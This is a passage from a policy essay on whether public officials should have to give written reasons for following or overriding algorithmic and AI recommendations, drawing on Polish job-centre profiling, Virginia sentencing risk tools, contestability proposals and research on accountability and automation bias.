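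People refused asylum are unusually ready to challenge the decision. According to the House of Commons Library, about three-quarters of those refused between 2004 and 2021 appealed, and almost a third of the appeals succeeded. They have a lot at stake and can take their case to a judge. Other government decisions are harder to challenge. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, point out that people on low incomes often can't pay a lawyer or take time off work, and that free legal services are very limited. The sum involved can also be too small to justify a challenge, and people who don't know an AI tool was used won't ask what it did.

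One person's successful challenge may not help anyone else. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several Robodebt cases that the scheme's method of averaging income could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the scheme continued until 2019.

### When challenges make officials more deferential

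The prospect of an appeal affects the official's calculation differently depending on what the system recommends. In the earlier model, an official received 4 units of blame from his office for wrongly adopting a recommendation and 10 for wrongly overriding one, and the paperwork was the same either way. He therefore adopted any recommendation he thought at least 29% likely to be right. Suppose possible appeals add 6 units of blame for a wrongful refusal and none for a wrongful approval. These figures are also invented.

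If the system recommends refusal, his loss from a wrong adoption is now 10, the same as from a wrong override, and his threshold rises to 0.50. The threat of a challenge has removed his reason to defer. If the system recommends approval, the threat gives him more reason to defer. His loss from a wrong override is now 16, while his loss from a wrong adoption is still 4, so he approves claims that he thinks have only a 20% chance of being valid. He also knows that if he refused, the claimant's lawyer would argue that the department's own system had approved the claim. Disclosing the system's output to claimants, which the barristers want, would make that argument easier.

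Challenges can also make officials more likely to follow unfavourable recommendations when the decision is about an amount. Suppose a tool recommends 20 hours of home care a week for a disabled man who asked for 40, and the official thinks 25 would be right. The man may well challenge either figure. If the official chooses 20, the council can defend it as the result of its standard method. If the official chooses 25, an override-only duty requires a paragraph of reasons, and the man's lawyer can attack every sentence of it. The official may therefore settle for 20. A symmetric duty would give the lawyer written reasons to attack in both cases.

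If another team handles appeals and nobody tells the caseworker that her decision was overturned, challenges won't affect her next decision, whatever the system recommends.

### Contestability by design

Landau, Dempsey and their co-organisers held a workshop on these problems in January 2024, with officials, technology companies, academics and advocates. In Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, the organisers describe one participant with severe physical disabilities who had struggled to challenge Idaho's Medicaid agency after it automated its assessment of people's needs. (Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes.)

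The workshop produced 17 recommendations. Their main idea is that an agency should plan for challenges before it decides to use a system, and should be ready to abandon one that people cannot effectively contest. It should tell the public before adopting the system and tell individuals when it has played a part in their cases. It should also test the process for challenges on realistic cases before launch. Contractors shouldn't be able to use trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge. If the law grants treatment for "medical necessity", the claimant must be able to rely on evidence that the software never considered.

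Landau and colleagues also want agencies to monitor challenges, because a high rate may indicate a flaw. A low rate is much weaker evidence that there is no flaw. At present, for example, almost no asylum applicants can complain about a faulty summary, because they don't know that one exists.

Their demand for reproducibility bears most directly on adoption. The same inputs should produce the same output when somebody challenges a decision, so agencies must keep old versions of their systems. That is feasible for a fixed formula but harder for a tool like Asylum Policy Search, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The Home Office would need to save the answer that the caseworker read. Only a record from the time of the decision can show what she made of that answer, yet they don't specifically recommend that officials explain why they agreed with a system.

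The organisers hoped to influence the AI rules that the White House's Office of Management and Budget was drafting under an executive order by President Biden. The final rules, published in March 2024, required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them, and to offer human review. The workshop deserves little credit for these requirements, because both were already in the draft of November 2023. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and M-25-21, the memorandum that replaced the rules that April, dropped the duty to notify people. The federal government does not appear to have adopted the binding standards on contestability that the organisers asked for.

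## What happens when only overrides must be explained?

Staff at Polish job centres could accept a computer's recommendation without comment but had to justify rejecting it, and they rejected fewer than one in a hundred. Judges in Virginia could ignore a recommendation for a lighter punishment without explaining why, and they did so for more than half of the defendants who received one. This suggests that having to write a reason discourages overrides. But counsellors and judges work under different pressures, and a low override rate can have several causes, some of them legitimate.

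### Polish job centres

*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how Poland's employment offices used a 24-item questionnaire to sort job seekers into three groups, called profiles. The software filled in eight items from data the office already held, such as age, education and time out of work, and a counsellor filled in the rest during an interview. Each answer carried points, and the points determined the profile. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. About a third of the unemployed were placed in the third profile, and most of them got no help in practice because offices rarely ran the few programmes open to them.

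A counsellor could accept the computer's profile without giving a reason. To change it, he had to type a justification, and the software warned him that it recorded every change. The ministry could then check what he had done. Counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute this partly to the justification, which took time and invited scrutiny. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, puts the rate at just under 1%. It attributes this mostly to lack of time, but also to fear of what supervisors would do if somebody later questioned the decision.

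Counsellors had little time for each interview. In 2014 the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less, which left about 15 seconds per question. A justification that took four minutes to type would have at least doubled the length of those interviews.

Nearly half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once. But if each had profiled 234 people and all had been equally willing to override, about three-quarters would have changed at least one. The figure of 234 is a caseload, which is only a rough guide to how many people each counsellor profiled, but the gap suggests that some staff overrode occasionally while others never did. This would fit reports that some local managers banned overrides.

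Counsellors could also influence the result less visibly, because they chose most of the answers that went into it. One question was about what made it hard for the person to find work. Its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record, although both came up in interviews. One counsellor said that for a homeless person she would tick "too much competition" if the real obstacle was the lack of an address, and poor job-search skills and self-presentation if it was hygiene. Another approach was to ask about a listed problem that might go with homelessness, such as bad health. Some counsellors made sure that the person ended up in the third profile, whatever the score.

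Ticking a different answer required no justification. A reader of the log would see that the counsellor had accepted the computer's recommendation, but not that the counsellor had decided what it would be. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska don't show that counsellors did this to avoid the justification, and counsellors would have had to fit awkward answers into the list anyway. But the override rate clearly understates how much counsellors' own judgement affected the profiles. That judgement wasn't always kind, since the third profile cut a homeless person off from most help. Unemployed people couldn't see which answers the counsellor had ticked or appeal against their profile.

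A high adoption rate is also weak evidence of trust. Staff accepted more than 99% of the computer's profiles, yet in the government's evaluation 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% thought the system should change. "Useless" might mean that the profiles were wrong, or only that they added nothing to what the counsellor already knew. The Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 because the government, instead of parliament, had decided what data the system would use. The government then moved to abolish it by December 2019.

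### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's sentencing guidelines recommend a range of punishment for most felonies. Judges do not have to follow them, but the Code of Virginia's *Use of discretionary sentencing guidelines* (2006) required a written explanation of any sentence above or below the range, and the rule still applies.

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it also set a goal of diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. The new Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission built a risk score to choose them, and courts across the state began using it in July 2002. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied its effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*.

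The Commission had studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to find out which characteristics predicted another felony conviction within three years. The resulting checklist gave points for age, sex, employment, marital status, type of offence and criminal record. It covered people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who had no violent record and whom the guidelines would otherwise send to jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor added up the points and, if the total was low enough, ticked a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which was printed on the cover sheet under the guidelines range. Judges who wanted to see the score had to look in the worksheets behind the cover sheet.

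The tick widened the range of sentences that counted as following the guidelines. Suppose, as an invented example, that the guidelines recommended seven to sixteen months for a man convicted of theft. Without the tick, a judge had to explain a sentence of probation in writing, but with it the judge could choose either probation or a year of incarceration without giving reasons. So judges had to explain departures from the guidelines, but they could follow or ignore the risk tool without explanation. Fewer than half of the defendants whom the tool recommended for diversion received it.

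None of this showed up in the official statistics. The Commission reports how often judges comply with the guidelines, and that rate had stayed at around 80% since 2000. A judge who diverted every recommended defendant and a judge who diverted none could both have had perfect compliance rates.

The Commission still counts this way. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) gives an agreement rate of 81.4% for the year to June 2025. When an alternative programme is recommended, the judge counts as agreeing whether he uses it or imposes a prison term within the ordinary range. A newer rule also raises the rate. Since July 2021, the bottom of the range has dropped, often to zero, if the judge finds that the defendant showed remorse, accepted responsibility or gave substantial help. Judges recorded this finding in 17.8% of cases, and in just over half of those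 it turned a departure into agreement. Without the rule, the rate would have been about 72%.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the tool's influence by comparing defendants with scores just above and below the cut-off, who were therefore almost equally risky. Those who narrowly earned the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation clearly affected sentencing, but it marked the defendant as low risk, gave the judge official backing for leniency, and spared the judge from writing a reason for it. The comparison can't separate these effects.

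A second tool, for sex offenders, worked in the opposite direction. A high enough score raised the top of the range by 50%, 100% or 300%, so judges could impose longer sentences without explaining them. Offenders just above a cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up than those just below, and their sentences were 34% longer. With both tools, sentences moved in the direction that no longer required an explanation. This is what one would expect if judges dislike writing explanations, but also if they simply respect the recommendations.

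After the sex-offender tool was introduced, incarceration rates and sentence lengths for these offenders fell, although its forms only permitted harsher sentences. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges politically. In interviews, many judges said that releasing someone who reoffends hurts them more than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A judge who could point to a low score may have felt safer being lenient, even though the tool did not recommend leniency.

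The nonviolent tool shifted jail and prison terms from low scorers to high scorers but left the total unchanged. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust fall in reoffending, and judges seemed to use the tool less over time. Age was one reason the tool had little effect. The young are more likely to reoffend, so being young raised a defendant's score considerably, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After the tool arrived, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and it would have risen by 15 if judges had always followed the recommendations. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) concluded that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences, and that judges departed from the tool in ways that suggest they had other aims.

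These judges may have assessed the risk correctly and still thought that a 20-year-old deserved another chance, even if he was likely to reoffend. None of them had to write that reason down, so two economists had to work it out from years of sentencing data.

Judges also departed from the tool in ways that are much harder to defend. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), a position paper on how people should supervise AI agents, discusses the 2024 article's finding that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than those of White defendants with the same score. The gap remained after adjusting for the guidelines and the judge, and after testing whether Black defendants were riskier than their scores implied. Lumbroso separates this gap from the effect of the score itself, since Black defendants were also ten percentage points less likely to be classed as low risk than White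 defendants facing the same recommended sentence. It is uncertain whether the tool widened the gap in sentences, because the estimated change was small and not statistically significant.

Lumbroso objects that no one had to give reasons for the choices that produced the gap. As a result, the pattern came to light only years later, in a statistical study, and nobody can now examine the grounds for any individual sentence. He wants both the recommendation and the judge's response to it to be justified, whether or not the judge departs from the guidelines. As a precedent, he cites a 1980 New Jersey case in which the state's Supreme Court reversed a judgment because the judge had not shown how he estimated the sum he awarded.

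He does not claim that written reasons would have narrowed the gap, since a judge can find a respectable reason for almost any sentence. Reasons alone would not have revealed the gap either, because no judge would write that he was harsher on a man for being Black. But they might have helped once the statistics had shown it. If "poor prospects of rehabilitation" had turned up far more often in the files of Black defendants with low scores, the Commission would have known what to ask its judges about.

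The reasons that Virginia does require vary in how much they explain. In the year to June 2025, the Commission could not discern a reason for 337 of 1,677 sentences below the guidelines (about 20%) or for 284 of 1,924 above them (about 15%). These shares are approximate because its report gives a somewhat different count of departures elsewhere. One of the most common reasons for a lighter sentence was "judicial discretion", which could apply to any lighter sentence. The most common reason in both directions was a plea agreement, which does not explain why the prosecutor agreed to it.

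A Virginia judge risks little by leaving out the reason for departing from the sentencing guidelines. According to *Discretionary Sentencing Guidelines*, a chapter in a guide for Virginia lawyers, a court's failure to file the explanation is not grounds for appeal. The departure itself may hurt the judge when legislators decide, every eight years, whether to reappoint him, because since 2009 their formal evaluation has included his rate of compliance with the guidelines. Any penalty therefore falls on judges who depart from the guidelines, however well they explain why.

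### What a low override rate can mean

Suppose that two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations and override 20 of them. These figures are invented.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 150 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 18 | 8 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 2 | 12 |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 4 | 154 |

Offices A and B both override 2% of AI recommendations. Office A has an excellent tool and alert staff. Office B has a mediocre tool, and its staff miss nearly all the errors and would have done slightly better by never overriding. An inspector can tell the offices apart only by knowing which recommendations were wrong.

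In Poland nobody could have known that, because there was no correct profile to check against and the profile itself affected what happened next. A man who received no help because the computer had classified him as hard to employ, and who then stayed unemployed, would seem to confirm the classification.

Even in Office B, the inspector would not know why staff did not correct the errors. They may not have had time to look. They may have noticed the errors but not wanted to write the justification, or feared the consequences if they were wrong. Or their manager may have forbidden overrides. To find out, the agency could plant wrong recommendations and have staff privately record their own view first. It could then change one condition at a time, in offices chosen at random, and see whether staff overrode more of the planted errors.

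| Why overrides are rare | Do staff spot the planted errors privately? | With more time per case | With no written reason for overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is accurate | Yes, and they override them | Little change | Little change |
| Staff have no time | Rarely | More overrides | Slightly more, as writing takes time |
| Staff avoid the paperwork | Often | Little change, unless the form was what took the time | More overrides |
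| Staff fear blame | Often | Little change | Little change, if the log still names them |
| Managers forbid overrides | Often | No change | No change |

Real offices will have several of these problems at once, as the Polish ones seem to have had, so the results would be messier than those in the table. It would make sense to assign whole offices to each condition, because managers set the local rules and colleagues talk to each other. Another group of offices could require reasons for both adoptions and overrides. The Home Office could run the same trial in IPIC by giving some caseworkers no rejection menu and others a menu for both accepting and rejecting.

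Comparing existing systems gives only weak evidence of what happens when overrides must be explained. Polish counsellors had to type a justification and hardly ever overrode the system. The Kentucky bail judges whom Albright studied needed only a couple of words and overrode often. Virginia's judges had to write nothing and ignored the tool more often than not. As expected, overrides were rarest where they took the most effort. But counsellors have supervisors and queues, while judges are used to deciding for themselves. The recommendations in both American cases were also for leniency, which is the riskier choice for a judge's reputation.

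### The case for making overrides harder

There is a serious argument for requiring reasons only for overrides, although the rule has so far looked like an accident of software design. The argument begins with how often human overrides make decisions worse.

The best-known evidence is a paper on bail decisions, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang. It found that 90% of the judges in the study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events.

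If most overrides are like that, a rule that discourages them is useful even if nobody reads the reasons. Suppose an official wants to override the tool in 100 cases and thinks he has a 55% chance of being right in each. If he judges his chances accurately, a form that deters him every time leads to ten fewer correct decisions, because the tool would be right in only 45 cases. If he is overconfident and would be right in only 40, the form leads to twenty more. An agency that suspects its staff of overconfidence could reasonably require the form. The form might also stop the overrides that should be stopped, since an official will find it harder to justify a hunch than to write down a definite fact he has noticed.

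Requiring reasons only for overrides also takes less staff time. If an agency handled 10,000 recommendations a year, overrode 3% of them and needed five minutes to write each reason, explaining the overrides would take 25 hours, while explaining every decision would take more than 800. Most of the extra time would go to unsurprising cases in which the official agreed with the tool.

If a tool applies fixed rules and the agency keeps the data, an inspector can work out later why the tool made a recommendation that an official followed without explanation. The inspector can't work out why an official overrode a recommendation unless the official recorded the reasons. An agency can also use overrides to find where its standard doesn't suit real cases. Virginia's Commission, for example, studies judges' reasons for departing from the guidelines when it considers revising them each year.

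Lobel (2024), a law professor at the University of San Diego, goes further in *Automation Rights*, arguing that the law should sometimes require automation and sometimes prohibit human intervention. She accuses lawmakers of a double standard because they list the failures of AI without comparing them with the failures of the people it would replace. She points out that human judgement is also opaque, and argues that a fair comparison would cover accuracy, how well each can explain itself, how easily its mistakes can be traced, and how fast it improves.

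Her best example is aviation. Aircraft may fly only a thousand feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and they are on autopilot. Pilots train for this, but they hand control to the autopilot where the margin for error is smallest. She also supports the California governor's veto of a 2023 bill that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks, because a human override might make the trucks less safe.

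Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) give similar advice to British public bodies in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a short guide based on 35 systematic reviews. They recommend letting control pass back and forth when people and a system are about equally good at a task, as when a driver switches off cruise control, because this keeps people alert. If one is clearly better, they recommend against passing control between them. When the better one is the machine, they think officials "should be effectively barred from interfering", because interference could make the results worse.

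A duty to explain only overrides is a mild version of this advice. Officials remain free to disagree with the AI and need only be sure enough to write a few words explaining why.

### When the official knows something the tool does not

The argument works well for aircraft separation. The task is to keep a set distance, everyone agrees on what counts as success, engineers can measure it, and the pilot has no information about altitude that the instruments lack. Government decisions often don't meet one or more of these conditions.

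Missing information is the most common problem. Suppose an office has 1,000 cases, of which 950 are ordinary and 50 involve a fact the tool doesn't record. In the ordinary cases, the tool is right 90% of the time and the official 80%. In the other 50, the tool is right 40% of the time and the official 90%.

| Who decides | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The official, in every case | 805 |
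| The tool, in every case | 875 |
| The tool, except that the official overrides in the 50 unusual cases | 900 |

The tool is clearly better on average, so an agency that looked only at the averages would bar overrides and lose 25 correct decisions. It would do better to discourage overrides in ordinary cases and make them easy in unusual ones. A form with the same requirements for both can do this only if officials who have a definite fact to cite find it easier to complete.

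The Polish offices are a discouraging test of that idea. A counsellor could have explained in one sentence that a man was homeless, but the questionnaire had no place for that fact. Some counsellors ticked a false answer instead of accepting the computer's profile and then explaining why it was wrong. The rule may also have filtered out hunches, but it did not get the good reasons recorded.

A tool can also have all the information but be built for a different goal. Virginia's score predicted reconviction, but judges also cared about how much punishment a young offender deserved. Counting their leniency as error assumes that preventing crime was the only purpose of the sentence. Requiring judges to explain their leniency in writing would have been fair, and "he is 20" would have been a good reason. Barring them from being lenient would have let the tool's designers settle a moral question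 that the law leaves to judges.

The prediction was weak in any case. Stevenson and Doleac tried to build a better score from the same sort of data, and even under ideal conditions it explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Their score and the official one could still sort many defendants into higher and lower risk, but neither predicted well enough for a judge's departure from it to amount to rejecting expert advice.

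Lobel's examples from public administration are less convincing than her aircraft example. She cites a study in which algorithmic tools improved the work of caseworkers who investigate child abuse. The caseworkers still made the decisions, so the study supports giving them a tool but did not test taking away their power to disagree with it. She also maintains that evidence shows that sentencing algorithms such as COMPAS, a commercial risk score, reduce racial bias. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of this statewide. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool had most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges punished them more harshly at the same score. Full compliance with the tool might have widened the gap slightly, though that result was not robust.

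Barring overrides can also be illegal. Zerilli and colleagues warn that officials who defer blindly to an algorithm may unlawfully fetter their discretion, and an agency that forbids officials to disagree with the algorithm leaves them no discretion. The advice makes sense if the agency divides the task first. A benefits office could stop caseworkers from changing the software's total for someone's income, while leaving them free to decide whether a payment was income or a loan. The guide recommends separating calculation from judgement in this way. IPIC's caseworkers exercise judgement when they decide whether a self-harm marker should stop a removal, so the guide's advice doesn't support discouraging them from overriding it.

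Adopting a recommendation can also reflect an official's bias. Zerilli and colleagues found some evidence that officials follow an algorithm selectively, when it confirms what they already suspected. An official who distrusts a claimant may readily accept a recommendation to refuse him, but override the same recommendation for a claimant he likes. If only overrides must be explained, he has to justify favouring the second claimant but not refusing the first.

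An agency that wants to defend the one-sided rule therefore needs figures that most agencies don't seem to collect. It would have to know how often its tool is right, how often overrides are right, and whether overrides are right more often when the official cites a fact that the tool lacks. The last can be hard to discover because some errors, such as jailing a person who would have behaved, leave no trace. The agency would also have to keep checking because the answer changes. The Virginia results come from a paper checklist in the early 2000s and the Polish ones from a 2014 questionnaire. A system built today may predict far better than either, which would strengthen the case for discouraging hunches, but it still couldn't take account of the homeless man's lost address if the form had no box for it.

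## Does having to give reasons improve judgement of AI advice?

In the closest test so far, people who had to give a reason for every decision were better at telling good AI suggestions from bad ones. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave students in a university data science course eight AI suggestions for improving a short piece of their own writing, four of them deliberately flawed. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones, while those who also had to write a reason for each choice accepted 41%. The duty to give reasons was symmetric, applying to both accepting and rejecting, but the students had nothing to lose by choosing wrongly.

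### The classroom experiment

Each student had 20 minutes to write a proposal for using educational data to settle a debate about teaching. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 then produced the suggestions. Each of the four flawed ones had a different problem: an invented theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical conclusion drawn from possible results, or a structure that doesn't suit a proposal. A note on the screen warned that AI content can include mistakes.

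The main comparison covers 129 students, whom Tao and colleagues assigned at random to one rule or the other.

| | Choice only | Choice and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time taken by students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median time taken by the other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

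On these averages, students who only had to choose made the right decision on about 4.6 of the eight suggestions, slightly better than the four expected from guessing. Students who also had to give reasons got about 5.8 right. They accepted each of the four flawed suggestions significantly less often, while their slightly higher acceptance of the sound ones could be due to chance. If the rule had only made students warier, they would have rejected more of the sound suggestions too.

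Requiring a separate decision on each suggestion did little to stop students accepting everything. Tao and colleagues gave another 62 students a screen like those in commercial writing tools, with an option to accept everything at once, and 32% used that option. Among the students who had to decide on each suggestion separately, 31% still accepted all eight. IPIC's caseworkers already decide case by case, and on this evidence a separate click for each recommendation does little to make them think.

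Students had to give a reason whether they accepted or rejected the recommendation, so neither choice saved effort. This makes the result easier to interpret than those from Poland or Kentucky, where agreeing with the recommendation took less work.

Writing the reasons took selective students about 22 seconds more per suggestion, and the extra time may have helped more than the reasons did. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that something was wrong, although they would then probably have rejected more of the sound suggestions as well. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations, and suggest an experiment in which some students write something equally long that doesn't evaluate the suggestion.

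Many of the reasons were poor. When students accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often wrote a few words of approval that would fit any suggestion, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Some relied on a general rule, for example that extra evidence is always welcome, and so accepted the invented theory. Others repeated the AI's claim that its change would improve the flow. Some students who rejected the flawed suggestions wrote "Not really necessary" for all four.

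Students could also make the right decision for bad reasons. Only 14 of those who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it was factually doubtful. Another 18 rejected it only because it was irrelevant to their argument or contradicted their argument. They might well have accepted an invented theory that supported them. Counting correct decisions would not distinguish the two groups, but a supervisor who read their reasons would know whom to train.

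Decisions improved even though so many of the reasons were shallow, so the benefit may come from looking for a reason before writing anything down. But students looking for a reason can only use what they know. Tao and colleagues worry that the rule mostly helps people who are already well prepared, because those who recognised the invented theory often drew on prior knowledge of the subject. Likewise, having to write a sentence about a self-harm marker won't teach a caseworker what the marker implies.

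### Why students are not officials

The students judged changes to a text they had just written, whereas a caseworker reads a stranger's file. They made eight decisions in one sitting, and the flaws were far more common than in most real tools. Tao and colleagues warn that only the difference between the groups is meaningful, and that the acceptance rates do not estimate what people do elsewhere.

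Even that difference would prevent fewer errors with a more accurate tool. Suppose a tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and officials accept wrong recommendations at the students' rates. They would adopt about 32 of the 50 if they did not have to give reasons, and about 20 if they did. So a thousand written reasons would prevent about a dozen errors. That could be well worth the effort if each error put somebody in detention, but the real number might be lower because people tend to overlook errors they rarely see.

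The students also had no reason to fear blame, because they answered anonymously and received no grade. The experiment is therefore relevant to automation bias, as with the caseworker who never opened the vulnerability tab. It can't show whether giving reasons would help his colleague, who saw the marker and accepted the recommendation to protect himself. In terms of the earlier blame model, giving reasons seems to have improved the students' estimates of whether a suggestion was right.

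### When accountability makes people think

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on people who expect to have to justify their opinions and concluded that only rather special kinds of accountability make people think harder. People have to learn, before they form a view, that they will have to justify it to someone whose own view they don't know. It helps if that person is well informed, interested in accuracy, entitled to ask, and more concerned with how the view was reached than with what it was. Tetlock later told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do nothing good for judgement.

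These conditions come from an earlier experiment. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their opinions on four disputed policies, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. They promised some participants complete anonymity. The others expected to justify their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. Half of all participants wrote down their thoughts before committing to a position, and half afterwards. The researchers then scored how far each person's notes recognised more than one side of the question and connected those sides.

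People who knew their partner's politics moved their stated opinions towards their partner's. Those who didn't know, and had not yet taken a position, wrote the most balanced notes because they had to anticipate objections from any direction. Those who had already taken a position used their notes to defend it, which Tetlock and colleagues call defensive bolstering.

A box for reasons can therefore help or harm judgement, depending on how the agency uses it. If a caseworker knows that his manager likes the tool and wants the backlog cleared, he will tend to write whatever supports accepting the recommendation. If the box opens only after he has clicked "accept", he is defending a choice he has already made. IPIC's menu for rejections has this fault, since the caseworker sees it after he has decided to reject. He would probably think hardest if he knew from the start that somebody might read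 his reason, but couldn't guess whether that reader wanted the woman with the marker to be removed or left alone.

Tao's students had no such reader, so accountability can't easily explain why they improved. Tao and colleagues cite research on learning showing that people who explain their reasoning notice gaps in their own understanding. Giving reasons could therefore help an official even if nobody read them. An agency can't count on that, because a caseworker who discovers that nobody reads his reasons may soon stop thinking about them.

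People who work in an organisation usually know what its members want to hear. In *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agencies, professional staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Those who had to account for their views did not always rely more on the most accurate information, and some gave more weight to information acceptable to the people they answered to. Similarly, staff in a benefits office that is proud of its new AI tool may learn which reasons cause no trouble.

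### Judging the method or the result

Officials who must give reasons have to answer for how they reached a decision, which psychologists call process accountability. Under outcome accountability, they answer for whether they turned out to be right. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) compare the merits of the two for intelligence analysts in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*.

Punishing analysts for events nobody could have foreseen is unfair, and people judged only on results learn to manipulate those results. Managers at the food company Heinz, whose bonuses depended on annual growth in earnings, changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth at the company's expense. But checks on method can become rituals that exist to satisfy outside critics, and analysts may put their effort into looking rigorous. Tetlock and Mellers think the organisation determines which danger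 is greater, and they recommend careful field trials before anyone changes the rules.

The two kinds of accountability also lead to different errors. In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) had people learn to predict an outcome from several imperfect clues. Those held accountable for their method stuck too closely to the rules, and those held accountable for results strayed too far from them. Group norms could weaken both tendencies.

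This is a serious warning for the symmetric duty, because an official who follows a recommendation can usually say that he followed procedure. If the agency's guidance is that staff should normally follow the tool, "I followed the recommendation in line with guidance" fully accounts for his method, and the duty may lead to more wrong adoptions. If the guidance requires caseworkers to open the vulnerability tab and read the latest medical report, one who wants to appear to follow procedure has to do both. Tao's students had no instruction to follow the AI, which may be why having to give reasons made them accept fewer flawed suggestions. Patil and colleagues similarly say that the benefits of judging people on method depend partly on how well the prescribed rules work.

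Over longer periods, judging people on results may work better than the early research suggested. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability, or to none, during a ten-month tournament. The accountable forecasters were more accurate, especially when they were judged on their results rather than their reasoning.

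Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, but officials often don't, as with the Polish profiles or a decision to jail a defendant. A public body could still judge its officials on results in some cases, such as when a tribunal overturns a refusal or when the body has deliberately planted a wrong recommendation. In other cases, it can judge them only on their account of how they reached the decision.

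### Accountability and automated aids

Researchers studying automation in aviation tested accountability long before agencies bought AI tools. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, first shows how often people make mistakes when a machine advises them. Eighty students performed simulated flying tasks on a computer, and half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told those students that the aid could be wrong but that their instruments never were.

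The aid contradicted the instruments six times, and the students followed it 3.9 of those times on average. Only one student never did. The students estimated that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Like the Polish counsellors, they followed advice that they didn't particularly trust.

On six other occasions the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of these events on average, against 0.2 among students who had no aid and had been watching for themselves. As with the people whom IPIC passes over, a duty to give reasons can't reach this kind of error. (Overall the aid was still worth having. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 events in 100, and students without it to about 84.)

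In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), Burdick, Skitka and colleagues found that people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance in a simulated cockpit made significantly fewer automation bias errors. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that automation bias fell when they made participants accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

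In *Automation bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpit displays made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they flew and used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but conscientiousness may explain both the feeling and the checking. The experimenters' demands may also have added little for people whose jobs already carried heavy responsibility. Caseworkers and judges resemble the pilots more than the students in this respect, so the large effect in Tao's classroom may be smaller in a government office.

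Telling people that they are responsible seems to do little. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an AI-assisted hiring experiment in which researchers stressed to participants that the final decision was theirs. This did not help, but showing several ratings for each candidate instead of a single overall score did. Agencies often promise that "a human remains responsible", but this result suggests that the promise alone won't change how the human decides. It could even be counterproductive, since people sometimes over-rely on AI to avoid responsibility, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes.

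### Judges and doctors

The experiments so far involved simulated tasks or students' work, but two others tested written reasons on professionals doing something close to their normal work. In 2018 the legal scholar Zhuang Liu published an experiment in which judges in China decided a case either with or without having to write reasons. He concluded that writing reasons reduced the influence of legally irrelevant facts. This supports the view of many lawyers that a result which "won't write", meaning one that is hard to justify in writing, is probably wrong. However, Liu and Xueyao Li later studied the legal techniques that judges use to rationalise biased decisions. A judge who has already taken against a defendant may still find a respectable legal argument for ruling against them.

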